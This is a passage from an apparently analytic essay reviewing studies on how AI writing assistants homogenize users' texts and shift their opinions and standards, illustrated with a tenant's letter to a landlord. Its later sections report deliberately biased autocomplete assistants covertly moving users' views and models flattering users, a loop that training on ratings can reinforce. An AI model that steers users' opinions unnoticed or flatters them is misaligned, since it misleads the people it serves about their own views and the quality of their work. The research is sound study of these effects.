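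The test may have encouraged this mistake. Participants saw only the finished sentence, and more than half said they used style as a clue. A sentence in their own words would naturally suggest that the idea was theirs too. But a finished letter gives the same misleading clue. A tenant who rewords the model's claim about housing law may reread the letter a week later, think they already knew the claim, and see no need to check it.

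These errors also limit what researchers can learn by asking people afterwards how much the model contributed. Someone who rewrites suggestions in their own words may sincerely report having had all the ideas. (Whether the suggestion also changed what they believe is a separate matter.)

### When light editing is agreement

Many of the writers in the political study had a good reason for preferring the AI paragraph, so their choice was not necessarily neglect. In 52.1% of the cases in which they preferred it, or about a third of all cases, they said it reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph did. People may not express their views perfectly in a paragraph written quickly for a paid study, and the model's version may come closer. If a tenant is certain that the landlord has broken the law but writes an apologetic letter, a more confident version from the model may reflect the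 tenant's view more accurately, in which case the change that Röttger and colleagues call a distortion would be a correction.

The writers' view of the AI paragraphs can be checked, because they had answered some of the same questions about themselves that readers answered about them. If the AI paragraphs were correcting the writers' own attempts, readers' impressions should have moved closer to these self-descriptions. Röttger and colleagues found that the impressions became less accurate. This is strong evidence against the writers' view where it concerns how they come across, such as how sure of their opinion they seem. It doesn't settle whether the AI paragraphs gave better arguments for what the writers believed, and the writers may have been right about that.

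Whether light editing counts as agreement depends on what the user would have done with a different draft. If a tenant using a model to write a letter would have corrected a wrong date for an engineer's visit, then leaving the right date unchanged is a way of approving it. If the tenant would have sent a harsher or softer letter just as readily, they have not approved the draft's tone in the same sense, even if they are happy with it. A user can therefore agree to some features of a draft and neglect others.

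The studies suggest that people respond to a draft's overall quality, but much less reliably to single false statements and small shifts in tone. Looking for shifts in tone helps only partly. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), people who set out to make AI drafts sound like themselves still left them closer to the model's style than to their own.

A user may also notice a change, dislike it and accept it anyway because they prefer the draft in other respects. Some of the writers who had read the warning about extremity may have made this trade knowingly, which would not be neglect. But they could choose only between their own paragraph and one that was usually clearer and somewhat more extreme, and had no option that was just as clear but no more extreme than their own views.

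## Whether editing restores the differences between users

According to premise 6, the differences between people survive if each user controls their own text. If the differences don't survive, texts written by different people become more alike, which is called homogenization.

Users' texts can become more alike even when every user is satisfied with their own. A tenant judges a letter against what they wanted from it. They would have to compare it with other people's letters to notice the similarity, and they have no reason to do that.

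Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, show mathematically how sensible individual choices can add up to this result. In one version of their model, writer i prefers a style rᵢ, the AI writes in a style q, and repeated use brings the writer's style to

aᵢ = (1 − λ) rᵢ + λ q.

Here λ is the writer's degree of conformity, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. If two writers conform equally, the difference between them becomes

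a₁ − a₂ = (1 − λ)(r₁ − r₂).

In the paper, a style is a set of frequencies for many language features, but a single number can show the effect. Suppose tenant A prefers a formality of 40 and tenant B prefers 80, the AI's default is 70, and λ is 0.75. A's letters settle at 62.5 and B's at 72.5, so the 40-point difference between them shrinks to 10 points.

Both tenants may have good reasons to conform this much, since the AI's prose is clear and saves them work. But one person's distinctive writing can benefit others. For example, a landlord who receives many letters in the same voice may take them all for form letters. Each tenant bears only a small part of that harm, so a group can conform more than is good for it even if each person makes a reasonable choice. Whether this happens depends on how much people conform, which experiments would need to measure.

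### Measuring how alike texts are

The usual measure gives each text its average similarity to all the others in its group. For n texts and a similarity function S, the score of text i is

Yᵢ = [1 / (n − 1)] · Σ S(Xᵢ, Xⱼ), summed over every j other than i.

In a group of three letters, each letter's score is its average similarity to the other two. If letters 1 and 2 have a similarity of 0.8, letters 1 and 3 have 0.6, and letters 2 and 3 have 0.7, then letter 1 scores (0.8 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.70, letter 2 scores 0.75 and letter 3 scores 0.65. The group average is 0.70. If the same people's letters averaged 0.80 after they started using a chatbot, the group would have become more homogeneous.

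A single text can affect the average a lot, because it is used to calculate every other text's score. Without letter 3 the group average would be 0.8, and without letter 2 it would be 0.6. Jo and Raghavan therefore estimated the uncertainty in their averages by leaving out each writer in turn and recalculating.

The result also depends on the choice of similarity measure, S. Word-level measures count shared words and phrases or test how far a computer can compress the texts. Embedding measures compare meaning and style. If one tenant writes "the boiler broke on Monday" and another writes "we have had no heating since the start of the week", a word-level measure rates the sentences as different because they share hardly any words, while an embedding measure probably rates them as similar. So when several people reword the same AI draft, their texts can look varied on a word-level measure but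 alike on an embedding measure.

Embeddings also mix ideas with wording and length. In the story-writing study by Li and colleagues, paraphrases made up 44% of what GPT-4 Turbo did to story elements in the all-AI chains. In one story, "rendering her unseen" became "shielding her from the eyes". Such changes can raise embedding diversity without altering the plot, and they think this explains most of the slight rise in diversity when the model revised its own stories. *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025) warns that AI answers may look more alike simply because they are longer.

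*Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) compared automatic measures of diversity with people's judgments. The correlation was 0.67 for vocabulary measures, 0.81 for embeddings and 0.93 for language models told which differences matter in the task. Embeddings are therefore a reasonable guide, but a result is more convincing if it holds across several embedding models.

### Early experiments

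*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) reviews three early experiments in which using AI made people's work more alike. Padmakumar and He found that argumentative essays became less diverse when people wrote them with a model tuned to follow instructions. Doshi and Hauser gave writers story ideas from a model, which improved individual stories but made them more similar to each other. Anderson and colleagues found that brainstormed ideas also became more alike. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) pooled six experiments from four studies and estimated that working with AI lowered diversity by 0.86 standard deviations, which is a large effect but is based on little data.

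### How far final texts move from the first AI draft

Jo and Raghavan argue that such experiments may overstate homogenization, because most limited people to one kind of help and gave them little reason to differ from one another. Their own two trials let people use a chatbot freely. They preregistered both, publishing their hypotheses and main analyses in advance.

In the first trial, 200 people wrote short stories. In the second, 400 people each wrote a pitch of 100 to 125 words for a digital camera, using a list of its features. Half the participants in each trial worked with GPT5-Mini and half wrote alone. The researchers promised half of each group a bonus for originality and the other half a bonus for technical quality.

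The main test used seven embedding models to compare the final texts of people who had used AI with those of people who had not. The AI-assisted texts were significantly more alike in 19 of the 28 comparisons across both trials and both kinds of bonus. The result was more consistent among people promised a bonus for quality (12 of 14 comparisons) than among those promised one for originality (7 of 14). The comparisons reuse the same texts, so they are not 28 separate pieces of evidence.

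The final texts were still much more varied than the first full drafts GPT5-Mini produced for the same groups. The table shows how much more alike the AI texts were than texts by people writing alone, as measured by one widely used embedding model. The last column is the difference for the final texts divided by the difference for the first drafts.

| Task and bonus | First AI drafts | Final texts | Share remaining |
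|---|---|---|---|
| Story, originality | 0.221 | 0.043 | 20% |
| Story, quality | 0.196 | 0.062 | 32% |
| Pitch, originality | 0.157 | 0.030 | 19% |
| Pitch, quality | 0.173 | 0.117 | 68% |

By this measure, people removed at least two thirds of the extra similarity in three of the groups, but only about a third of it when they wrote pitches for a quality bonus. The 95% confidence intervals extend roughly 20 percentage points either way. The comparison with first drafts was not preregistered, and it covers only the people who asked for a full draft, who were the large majority.

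In the stories, the extra similarity in wording had almost disappeared by the end, but most embedding measures still showed some extra similarity. Jo and Raghavan infer that people had changed the phrasing more than the narrative and style. In the pitches, the wording stayed more alike as well. A pitch has little room for variation, and the people writing for quality had a reason to repeat the listed features.

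The researchers also saved each text every five seconds, and in another exploratory analysis they found that AI-assisted stories grew steadily more varied during the session. The earliest part of this trend is unreliable because it includes only people who had already written 200 words. By ten minutes, 71 of the 100 AI users had reached that length, and the stories continued to grow more varied.

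### What the promise of a bonus changed

The effect of the bonuses was a preregistered question. Among people using AI, those promised a bonus for originality wrote more varied pitches than those promised one for quality, and the difference was significant on six of the seven embedding measures. In the story trial, which had only 50 people in each group, most of the estimates were in the same direction, but none was significant at the 5% level.

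On most measures, the first AI drafts of the pitches were about as similar to one another under the originality bonus as under the quality bonus. The promise of a bonus therefore seems to have changed what people did with a draft more than the draft they received. But originality bonuses went only to the top entries, while anyone who met the standard could earn a quality bonus, so some of the effect may come from competition. Separating the effect of competition from that of rewarding originality would take a contest for quality.

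Pitches written for the originality bonus also had slightly lower technical quality, as graded by OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. The lower quality doesn't explain their greater diversity, because they were more varied even among pitches with the same quality grade.

To see how people had achieved this variety, Jo and Raghavan measured adoption, the share of the final text that came from the model. They divided each final story into every possible run of ten consecutive words and searched for each run in the chatbot's answers. If a run appeared there, they checked the request that had produced the answer. A run that was already in the request counted as the user's own. Adoption is then

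A = runs that came from the model / all runs.

A 300-word story contains 291 such runs. If 194 of them came from the model, A is 0.67. For the much shorter pitches, the researchers used runs of three words.

Changing every tenth word of an AI draft would bring this score to zero, because every run would contain a changed word. Few people seem to have escaped detection by light rewording, since a second measure that recognized paraphrased sentences gave very similar results. Neither measure would detect someone who retold the model's plot in entirely new sentences.

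Most people kept either a large part of the model's text or very little of it. The originality bonus led people to keep less, although median adoption of the pitches remained high, at 0.67 for originality and 0.87 for quality. In the story trial, the texts of people who kept little were generally as varied as those of people writing alone, while the texts of people who kept a lot were more alike.

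In the story trial, low adopters averaged just under three requests to the chatbot. They were more likely than high adopters to ask for full drafts, but they made fewer requests afterwards.

People promised a bonus for original stories spent up to 50% longer writing prompts than those promised one for quality, but this brought little extra diversity. In the pitch trial, the originality group put hardly any extra effort into prompting but achieved much more diversity. Jo and Raghavan conclude that most of the recovered variety probably came from people's own writing and editing. Li and colleagues suggest a possible reason why hand edits could have this effect, which is that people writing or revising stories often dropped or transformed parts of the plot, whereas GPT-4 Turbo mostly reworded and elaborated what was there.

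The conclusion about hand edits is still an inference, because people were not randomly assigned to edit by hand or to prompt. Prompting also seems to have made some difference. Among the 23 people who requested at least three full story drafts, later drafts were closer than earlier ones to the stories people wrote alone, though both new requests and hand edits contributed to this change.

Experience with AI did not help people write more distinctive text. High adopters in the story trial rated their familiarity with AI writing at 1.84 on a 0-to-4 scale, and low adopters rated theirs at 1.26. More experienced users made more requests, but their prompts were not noticeably more sophisticated. They may have wanted something other than originality, such as speed.

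The findings about adoption, prompting effort and experience are all exploratory. People chose how much AI text to keep, so someone with a strong idea for a story may have kept less of that text and would have written something distinctive anyway.

### Stakes and similarity outside the laboratory

Jo and Raghavan suggest that competition for university places might partly counteract homogenization, because applicants want to stand out. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, give reason to doubt that high stakes are enough. They examined 7,462 applications to a competitive master's programme in public policy. In the 2025 cycle, 56% of applicants submitted at least one essay that detection software classified as mainly AI-written, although the programme prohibited AI use.

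This choice may have hurt them. In 2023 and 2024, each AI-written essay was associated with a 1.5 percentage point lower chance of admission, after adjustment for grades, test scores, recommendations and many other factors. Applicants who used AI could still have differed from the others in ways the data didn't capture. Isley and colleagues also did not measure how alike the essays were, so the study shows only that high stakes did not stop most applicants from submitting AI text.

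Participants in the trials knew that originality was the criterion, but applicants have more than one incentive. AI improved the grammar, style and clarity of applicants' essays. International applicants, who may have had more to gain from this, used it more than domestic ones (69% versus 39%). An applicant who thinks polish matters most, or who can't tell that a draft sounds like everyone else's, has less reason to rewrite it.

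Published papers in one field, human-computer interaction, don't show lasting uniformity either. Kosch and colleagues analyzed 14,262 papers published between 1982 and 2026 at CHI, the field's largest conference. Vocabulary became more varied. Papers began to share more phrasing in 2021, before ChatGPT's release, but the amount of shared phrasing had returned to its historical level by 2026.

These results are good evidence against the claim that AI has permanently narrowed the vocabulary of CHI papers. But they can't show what would have happened without AI, and the study relied mainly on word-level measures. In Jo and Raghavan's stories, the extra similarity disappeared on those measures but was still detectable with embeddings.

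### When the wording of a request changes the result

The same model can make texts more alike in some respects and less alike in others, depending on the request. In *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (Inoshita, Omura and colleagues, 2026), GPT5-Mini rewrote each of 1,375 student essays once under three different prompts, without the students taking part. GPT-5 then rated every essay from 1 to 5 on features such as cohesion and argument depth (the number of reasoning steps between a claim and its evidence).

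For each feature, the homogenization index is

HI = 1 − (variance after rewriting / variance before).

An index of 0.5 means that the variance in the essays' ratings fell by half, and a negative index means that it rose. For cohesion, the index was between 0.68 and 0.78 under all three prompts. After a simple request to improve the essay, the average rating rose from 2.09 to 4.07 for the least cohesive third of the essays and from 3.49 to 4.12 for the most cohesive third, which reduced the gap between them from 1.40 points to 0.05.

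A request to improve the essay removed 47% of the variance in argument depth, while a request to strengthen the argument, add counterarguments and improve coherence increased it by 89%. Inoshita and colleagues conclude that a specific request can make essays more varied instead of more alike.

Their ratings of argument depth support a more cautious conclusion.

| Essays | Average depth | Standard deviation |
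|---|---|---|
| Students' originals | 2.13 | 0.27 |
| "Please improve" | 3.04 | 0.20 |
| Rewrite in the model's own way | 3.05 | 0.19 |
| Strengthen the argument | 3.36 | 0.37 |
| Written by GPT5-Mini alone | 3.37 | 0.35 |

Essays rewritten to strengthen the argument had almost the same average and spread as essays that GPT5-Mini wrote without any student draft. The extra variation therefore may not reflect differences between the students at all. It is also variation in how deep the arguments were, not in what they argued. If the model had added the same counterargument to every essay but developed it further in some than in others, the depth ratings would have spread out while the content became more alike. (Models can also push essays in a shared direction, as they did with the essays on self-driving cars.)

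The experiment shows that prompts matter, because the researchers changed only the prompt. To show that a specific prompt preserves differences between students, they would also need to show that the rewritten essays still differed in the ways the originals had.

### One assistant or several

If everyone's text moves toward the same model's defaults, using several models might preserve more of the differences between users. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 247 people, who each wrote one argumentative and one creative essay. Some wrote alone, some received short comments from either GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.6, and some received comments from both. When both models commented, each had its own role, such as raising counterarguments or checking logic and evidence.

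The researchers used a language model to extract three to five main ideas from each essay and then measured how similar the ideas were across writers. The average similarity was 0.735 for people writing alone, 0.748 with one assistant and 0.737 with two. Compared with writing alone, using one assistant made ideas significantly more alike (p = 0.033), but using two did not (p = 0.95).

The direct comparison between one assistant and two was not quite significant (p = 0.065), so the advantage of having two is uncertain. The design also changed both the number of models and their roles, so one model playing both roles might have worked just as well. People with two assistants also felt overwhelmed or confused more often.

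Some evidence suggests that assistants' roles matter more than the number of models. *We're Different, We're the Same* found that different models' answers to creative tasks resemble one another more than different people's answers do. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) describes a large-scale test in which separate models also gave very similar answers to open-ended prompts, which the researchers who ran it called the "Artificial Hivemind" effect. Two assistants with the same role could therefore steer many writers toward the same ideas, even if they use different models.

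*Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) repeated Doshi and Hauser's story experiment but gave the AI varied personas. In the original, with 293 writers, receiving one AI idea raised the similarity score by 0.87 points. In the new version, with 97 writers, the estimated change was −0.49 points, not significantly different from zero. The upper end of its 95% confidence interval was about +0.5, below the original estimate, so the smaller sample probably doesn't explain the whole difference. But comparing two separate experiments provides weaker evidence than a single experiment that randomly assigned writers to varied or ordinary AI ideas.

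### When similarity means a loss of control

Similar texts don't by themselves show that anyone lost control. A shared format can make letters easier to read, and the writers may have had similar aims.

Random assignment rules out part of this objection. On average, the people who wrote with GPT5-Mini started with the same aims as the people who wrote alone, so shared aims can't explain why their texts were more alike. However, texts by people writing alone also differ in ways the writers don't want, such as spelling mistakes or paragraphs in a confusing order. If a chatbot helps every tenant write a well-organized letter, the letters become more alike because each tenant gets more of what they wanted. This could explain much of why student essays became more alike in cohesion, but it is a less convincing explanation for stories that share an opening or a plot.

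People promised a bonus for originality are a clearer case, because they had a reason to make their texts different from everyone else's. In half of the comparisons, the texts they wrote with the chatbot were still significantly more alike than those of people writing alone, which suggests that using it made being different harder. But the same trials also show that users had some control, because changing only the promised bonus changed how varied the pitches were, which meets the counterfactual definition of control.

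Variety doesn't prove control either. Imagine a chatbot that picked a level of formality at random for every letter. A thousand tenants would send letters in a wide range of tones, but a tenant who wanted an informal letter would be no more likely to get one than anybody else. What matters for control is whether the differences between texts match the differences between the people who wrote them. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, review evidence that AI-generated text weakens this connection, making it harder to infer an author's traits from their writing. (In the political study, AI assistance likewise narrowed the range of readers' impressions of the writers.)

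The same distinction applies when people restore diversity by hand. In the study by Li and colleagues, a different person usually handled each stage, so a reviser who made a story more distinctive was adding their own ideas, not recovering an earlier writer's. Someone who revises their own story might be adding new ideas or recovering their earlier ones.

Jo and Raghavan's story trial could support a more direct test, because participants outlined their stories before they could use the chatbot. Researchers could check whether each final story resembles its writer's outline more than it resembles other people's outlines, and whether that match is weaker for people who used AI. Jo and Raghavan used the outlines only to check that the groups had started out about equally varied.

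## Whether users' own preferences move toward the model's

According to premise 5, users judge a draft by standards that the model did not set. Suppose the tenant asks for a blunt letter and the model writes a diplomatic one. After a few more requests the letter is still diplomatic, but the tenant is now happy with it. Whether the tenant has lost control depends on why they changed their mind.

### Four reasons for being content with a diplomatic letter

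The tenant may have learned a good reason for diplomacy, for example that a court might one day read the letter. They may have discovered what they wanted all along, because seeing the complaint on the page reminded them that they have to deal with this landlord for another year. They may have settled, still preferring a blunt letter but not thinking it worth another round of requests. Or they may have got used to the tone after reading several diplomatic drafts. The last case is preference drift, a change in what a user wants or believes that comes from exposure to the model's output and not from any reason the user could defend.

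All four tenants send the same letter and say they are satisfied. To tell them apart, researchers first need a record, made before the first draft, of what each tenant wanted, since people's memories of what they wanted may also have changed. Röttger and colleagues took this precaution by having writers rate their agreement with each proposition before seeing any AI text. Three further observations would then help distinguish the tenants.

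| Why the tenant is content | Offered an equally good blunt letter | Had another model written blunt drafts | A month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned a reason | Declines it and can explain why | Wants bluntness, unless those drafts gave the same reason | Wants diplomacy while the reason holds |
| Discovered a preference | Declines it | Wants diplomacy anyway | Wants diplomacy |
| Settled | Takes it | Gets the blunt letter they wanted | Asks for bluntness again |
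| Drifted | Declines it | Wants bluntness | May want bluntness again |

A person can write a first letter only once, so comparing two models requires separate groups of people. Suppose 200 tenants all record a goal of 2 for politeness on a scale from 0 to 10. Half use a model that defaults to 7, and half use one that defaults to 2. Afterwards the first group wants a politeness of 5 and the second group wants 3. The 2-point difference between the groups comes from the models. The second group's rise from 2 to 3 can't be a pull toward its model's default of 2, so discovery is a more likely explanation.

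Learning and drift are the hardest to separate, because both depend on what the model wrote and either can last. One test is to give some people the model's arguments as a plain list. If the list changes minds as much as the drafts do, the arguments are probably responsible. For political opinions, *DeliberationBench* (2026) proposes a comparison with earlier deliberative polls, in which people hear several sides of an issue and then give their opinions again. If opinions change in much the same way after a discussion with a model, that would suggest people had responded to reasons.

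### Opinions after writing with a biased assistant

Experiments with deliberately biased assistants come close to the comparison between two models. Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, describes the first, in which Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others had an assistant that suggested text as they typed and was biased for or against social media. People with an assistant were twice as likely as those without one to write a paragraph that matched the assistant's bias, and significantly more likely to say afterwards that they held the same opinion.

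Discovery can't fully explain this result, because the two assistants moved people in opposite directions. Settling could explain the paragraphs, but it explains the survey answers less easily, since people could answer however they liked without rewriting anything. Some may have chosen answers that were consistent with what they had just written. If not, the remaining explanations are learning and drift.

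A follow-up in March 2026 tested more than 2,500 people on issues such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, those who saw biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the assistant's position on a five-point scale than those who wrote alone. Their views shifted even if they accepted none of the suggestions, and a disclaimer about AI mistakes did not prevent this. About three quarters of those with an assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced.

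The follow-up also included a test similar to the plain-list test. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* reports that the suggestions changed people's views more than the same arguments did as static text, so the content of the arguments doesn't seem to explain the whole shift. But this doesn't prove drift, because people may have paid more attention to arguments that appeared in the middle of their own sentences than to a list.

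In both experiments the researchers told the assistant which side to take, so the effects are probably larger than those of an ordinary assistant with a slight lean. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) adds that paid participants may care less than real users whether accepted text says what they mean. This is a bigger problem for the paragraphs than for the survey answers. Participants also gave their ratings soon after writing, and ratings taken a month later would be better evidence of a lasting change.

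### How a suggestion becomes the writer's own point

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how such assistants influence people. They had 19 people write about social media with an assistant based on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, instructed to be either positive or critical. A suggestion appeared at the cursor whenever the writer paused for about two seconds. Right after each session, the researchers replayed it and asked the writer what they had been thinking at each point.

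Many writers said that a suggestion interrupted them before they had worked out what to say. They then considered whether they agreed with it instead of what they themselves thought about social media. If they broadly agreed, they often accepted the suggestion and added examples from their own lives. One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong", and ended up writing about fake news and harassment. Another argued against an assistant that was positive about social media, and so wrote about the points in its suggestions. Bhat and colleagues call this *reactive writing*.

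They then analyzed 1,291 logged sessions from Jakesch's experiment, 829 with an assistant and 462 without. GPT-4o sorted the suggestions and the essays into 20 topics, such as loneliness and access to news. When writers saw at least one suggestion on a topic, the odds that their essay covered it were 3.97 times as high as when they saw none. If 20% of essays would otherwise have mentioned loneliness, this would raise the share to about 50%. In the text that writers typed themselves, the odds were still 1.65 times as high, which would raise 20% to about 29%. Each suggestion on a topic was associated with about 4.4 more words on that topic in the finished essay, and about 2 more in the text the writer had typed.

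Counting accepted words understates the assistant's influence. The median writer accepted only 28 words of a 112-word essay, but some of the other 84 words were about topics the assistant had introduced. On average, writers took about 31% of their text from the assistant but finished only 7.5% sooner, probably because they spent much of the time reading suggestions.

The odds ratios partly reflect the writer's influence on the assistant. The assistant based its suggestions on the text so far, so someone who had already started writing about loneliness was more likely to see suggestions about it. Bhat and colleagues say their findings are not strictly causal. The comparison between groups is stronger evidence, because Jakesch and colleagues assigned the assistants at random. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction and bullying than people without one, and those with the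 positive assistant wrote more about global connections. In the critical group, addiction and distraction made up 18.6% of the suggestions and 14.5% of the essays.

The writers interviewed generally felt in full control. One said he had not been influenced because "in the end I chose not to use some of its suggestions". Another noticed that she had moved away from her neutral position but didn't mind, since she could have taken the text back. Three participants found the assistant intrusive, and one of them typed quickly to stop suggestions from appearing.

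These writers judged each suggestion by whether they agreed with it, and their own standard may not have changed. But many people agree both that social media keeps friends in touch and that it spreads false news, so the assistant could fill their essays with either point. This looks more like settling for acceptable text than a drift in preferences, although the survey answers in Jakesch's experiment suggest that people's opinions moved as well.

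Bhat and colleagues deliberately studied a strong case, with a biased assistant and frequent interruptions. In a chat, users at least write a request before they see any text, which gives them time to think of their own points.

### Arguing with a chatbot

People seem harder to persuade when they know the model is arguing against them. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025) recruited 266 people to each consider one of 50 controversial topics, such as whether parents should track their children by GPS. Two groups debated the topic for at least ten minutes with GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to take the opposite side. In one of these groups, the model also had personal information about the participant. A control group read a statement opposing their view and could search the web.

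The table shows the average change in opinion on a five-point scale, regardless of direction.

| Group | Change in people's opinions | Change in the model's stance |
|---|---|---|
| Read a statement | 0.75 | (no conversation) |
| Debated the standard model | 0.87 | 1.19 |
| Debated the personalized model | 0.93 | 1.48 |

People who debated the model changed their opinions only slightly more than the control group, and the differences were not statistically significant. The model's stance changed more than the debaters' opinions did. The person and the model ended closer together than they began in 133 of the 166 debates. The model moved more in 89 of these, and the person moved more in 36.

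Jiang and colleagues conclude that human opinions barely shifted. But the control group also read an opposing statement, so the experiment shows only that a debate added little to the effect of reading one. The measure also ignores the direction of change. If half the people move one point toward the model and half move one point away, the average change is one point, even though the group's average opinion is the same. Some of the 0.75 may therefore come from people answering slightly differently the second time. The experiment was also fairly small, and the 95% confidence interval for the effect of debating the standard model runs from about −0.2 to 0.5 points.

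The model's shift also has two possible explanations. Participants may have persuaded it, or it may have drifted away from a position it was only role-playing, as the models told to be sarcastic did when nobody argued with them. Either way, GPT-4o is not the only model that shifts. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) found that GPT-5's stated beliefs changed in up to 72.7% of cases when another model tried to persuade it with facts. Claude 4 was much harder to persuade.

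Other experiments have found larger effects on people. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 59% of participants changed their opinion after talking to a chatbot that opposed them, compared with 31% after talking to a balanced one. The second figure suggests that nearly a third of people may change their answer after any discussion. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) reports that attitudes moved by 0.59 standard deviations between the start and end of a conversation. Part of that shift could come from people with strong initial views giving more moderate answers the second time.

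*The AI's Poker Face* (2026) is more relevant to ordinary assistants, because one of its voice chatbots had no side to argue for. On a scale from −5 to 5, that chatbot moved people by 0.37 points compared with a control group, while the two that argued for a side moved them by 0.96 and 0.38 points in opposite directions. The neutral chatbot could have moved people because the model leans to one side by default, or because talking the issue through helped them work out what they thought.

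Knowing about a bias may not be enough to resist it. In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), people chatted with politically biased models without being warned, and those who noticed the bias were influenced no less than those who did not. The difference between debates and writing assistants may instead depend on who makes the argument. People debating a model think of replies to it, while people building on its suggestion come up with reasons and examples to support it. Bhat and colleagues note that people find arguments they have developed themselves more persuasive. No experiment cited here directly compared debates with writing assistants.

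### Habits and preferences over months and years

Most of these studies lasted less than an hour. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) covers a longer period, analyzing about 140,000 conversations that 7,955 users had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024. It looks only at the first message of each conversation and separates what the user asked for from how they phrased it. In "please write a letter to my landlord", the letter is the request and "please" is part of the phrasing.

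Among regular users, the number of different kinds of request kept growing steadily, while the number of different phrasings soon levelled off. If i is the number of conversations so far, the averages fit

requests ≈ 0.645 i + 0.898

phrasings ≈ 1.004 ln(i + 0.768) + 0.450.

These formulas give about 4 kinds of request after 5 conversations and 14 after 20, while kinds of phrasing rise from about 2 to 3.5. Early habits also tended to last. Users who had typed "please" in one of their first five conversations used it in 29% of later ones, compared with 2.5% for everyone else.

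Zhu and colleagues attribute part of this persistence to early experience, but polite people would say "please" early and late anyway. Their statistical model allows for differences between users but assumes that these are unrelated to how people phrased their first messages, which is hard to believe. Habits could also change, as users began to experiment again when they switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

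Fixed phrasing is not preference drift, and different users' phrasings did not become more alike over time. It can still give the model's defaults more room. A tenant who gets into the habit of typing "write a letter to" followed by a name may never mention tone, so the model will choose it in every letter. The tenant's preferences are unchanged but no longer appear in the first request. (The tenant may of course add them later in the conversation, which the study did not examine.)

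Zhu and colleagues cite some evidence from Shankar and colleagues of *criteria drift*, in which people's standards for a good output shift as they look at what the model produces. Premise 5 is about this kind of standard, whereas most of the experiments above measured political and social opinions. But criteria drift can also improve people's standards, since people grading a model's answers may notice a kind of mistake they hadn't thought of and add a rule against it.

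Broad preferences seem much more stable. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) went back to 530 people from 52 countries who had described in 2023 how they wanted AI to behave. By 2025, the share who used language models daily had risen from 5.3% to 32.3%, yet 92% agreed that their old description still reflected their preferences. When offered the chance to edit it, 47% did, mostly making small changes.

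This counts against the idea that heavy use soon replaces people's values with the model's. However, asking people whether they still agree with their own words encourages them to say yes. Asking them to describe their preferences again from scratch would have been a harder test. People can also keep the same general preferences while changing their standards for what satisfies them. A tenant may have wanted "honest and direct" writing in both years but considered a much gentler letter direct by the second.

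### Flattery in both directions

Influence running both ways may sound reassuring, since it means that the user is shaping the model too. But a model that moves toward the user can also damage the user's standard. Sycophancy, as Kirk and colleagues use the term, means excessive agreement, unwarranted flattery and avoiding disagreement. They had the same 530 people talk to four versions of Meta's Llama and used GPT-5.4 to rate every message for sycophancy from 1 to 10. They then estimated how each side's score depended on both scores one turn earlier:

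userₜ = a + ρ · userₜ₋₁ + 0.057 · modelₜ₋₁

modelₜ = c + φ · modelₜ₋₁ + 0.151 · userₜ₋₁

Here ρ and φ measure how much each side's own tone carries over from one turn to the next. Each side's effect on the other was positive and statistically significant, so flattery from one tended to bring more from the other. The users' effect on the models was larger.

The loop is weak, though. If a user's score rises by one point, the model's next score rises by 0.151, which adds only about 0.009 points (0.151 × 0.057) to the user's following score. If ρ and φ were equal, they would have to exceed about 0.91 for flattery to keep escalating. People rarely flattered the models, and about 90% of their scores were the lowest possible. Nobody varied the flattery at random, so a friendly topic might have raised both scores.

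When GPT-4o played the users, the pattern changed, and more flattery from the simulated user led to less from the model at the next turn. Tests that replace people with a model or a script may therefore miss this mutual influence.

A second feedback loop runs through training and may matter more. Two of the four versions had received extra training on people's ratings from 2023, and they scored 0.5 points higher for sycophancy than the others. In the new conversations, each extra point of sycophancy raised people's ratings by about 2.3 points out of 100, after adjusting for the length of the answers and other traits. Specific answers raised them by more, about 4.9 points. If developers train on such ratings, the next model will learn flattery from some users' ratings and use it on others who never asked for it.

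Sycophantic praise harms the user's standard because praise is informative only if a bad draft is less likely to receive it. Suppose the tenant writes a blunt letter and thinks there is a 50% chance that it is any good. An honest model would praise 90% of good letters and 20% of bad ones, so its praise raises that chance to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2), or about 82%. A sycophantic model might praise 95% of good letters and 90% of bad ones, so its praise raises the chance to only about 51%. A tenant who mistakes the sycophantic model for the honest one will be far too confident in the letter.

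In this example, the letter is as blunt as the tenant wanted, and their preference has not moved toward the model's. But the model has raised their opinion of the draft without giving them a reason to think it better. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025) found something similar with opinions about self-driving cars. Talking to a chatbot did not change people's average attitude, but among people whose chatbot adapted to their views in a neutral tone, 72.9% held those views as strongly as before or more strongly, the highest share in the study.

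Sycophancy may also influence users less than the information a model provides. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026), an experiment on attitudes to ranked-choice voting, found that biased information had a strong effect and sycophancy a smaller but significant one. But the two can work together. A model might agree at once that the letter should be blunt, praise the tenant's directness, and suggest complaining about the noise instead of asking for a rent reduction. If the tenant accepts the suggestion, the model has changed what they ask for, and they have less reason to suspect its influence because it gave way on tone, the point they were watching.

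## Changes to the tool that give users more say

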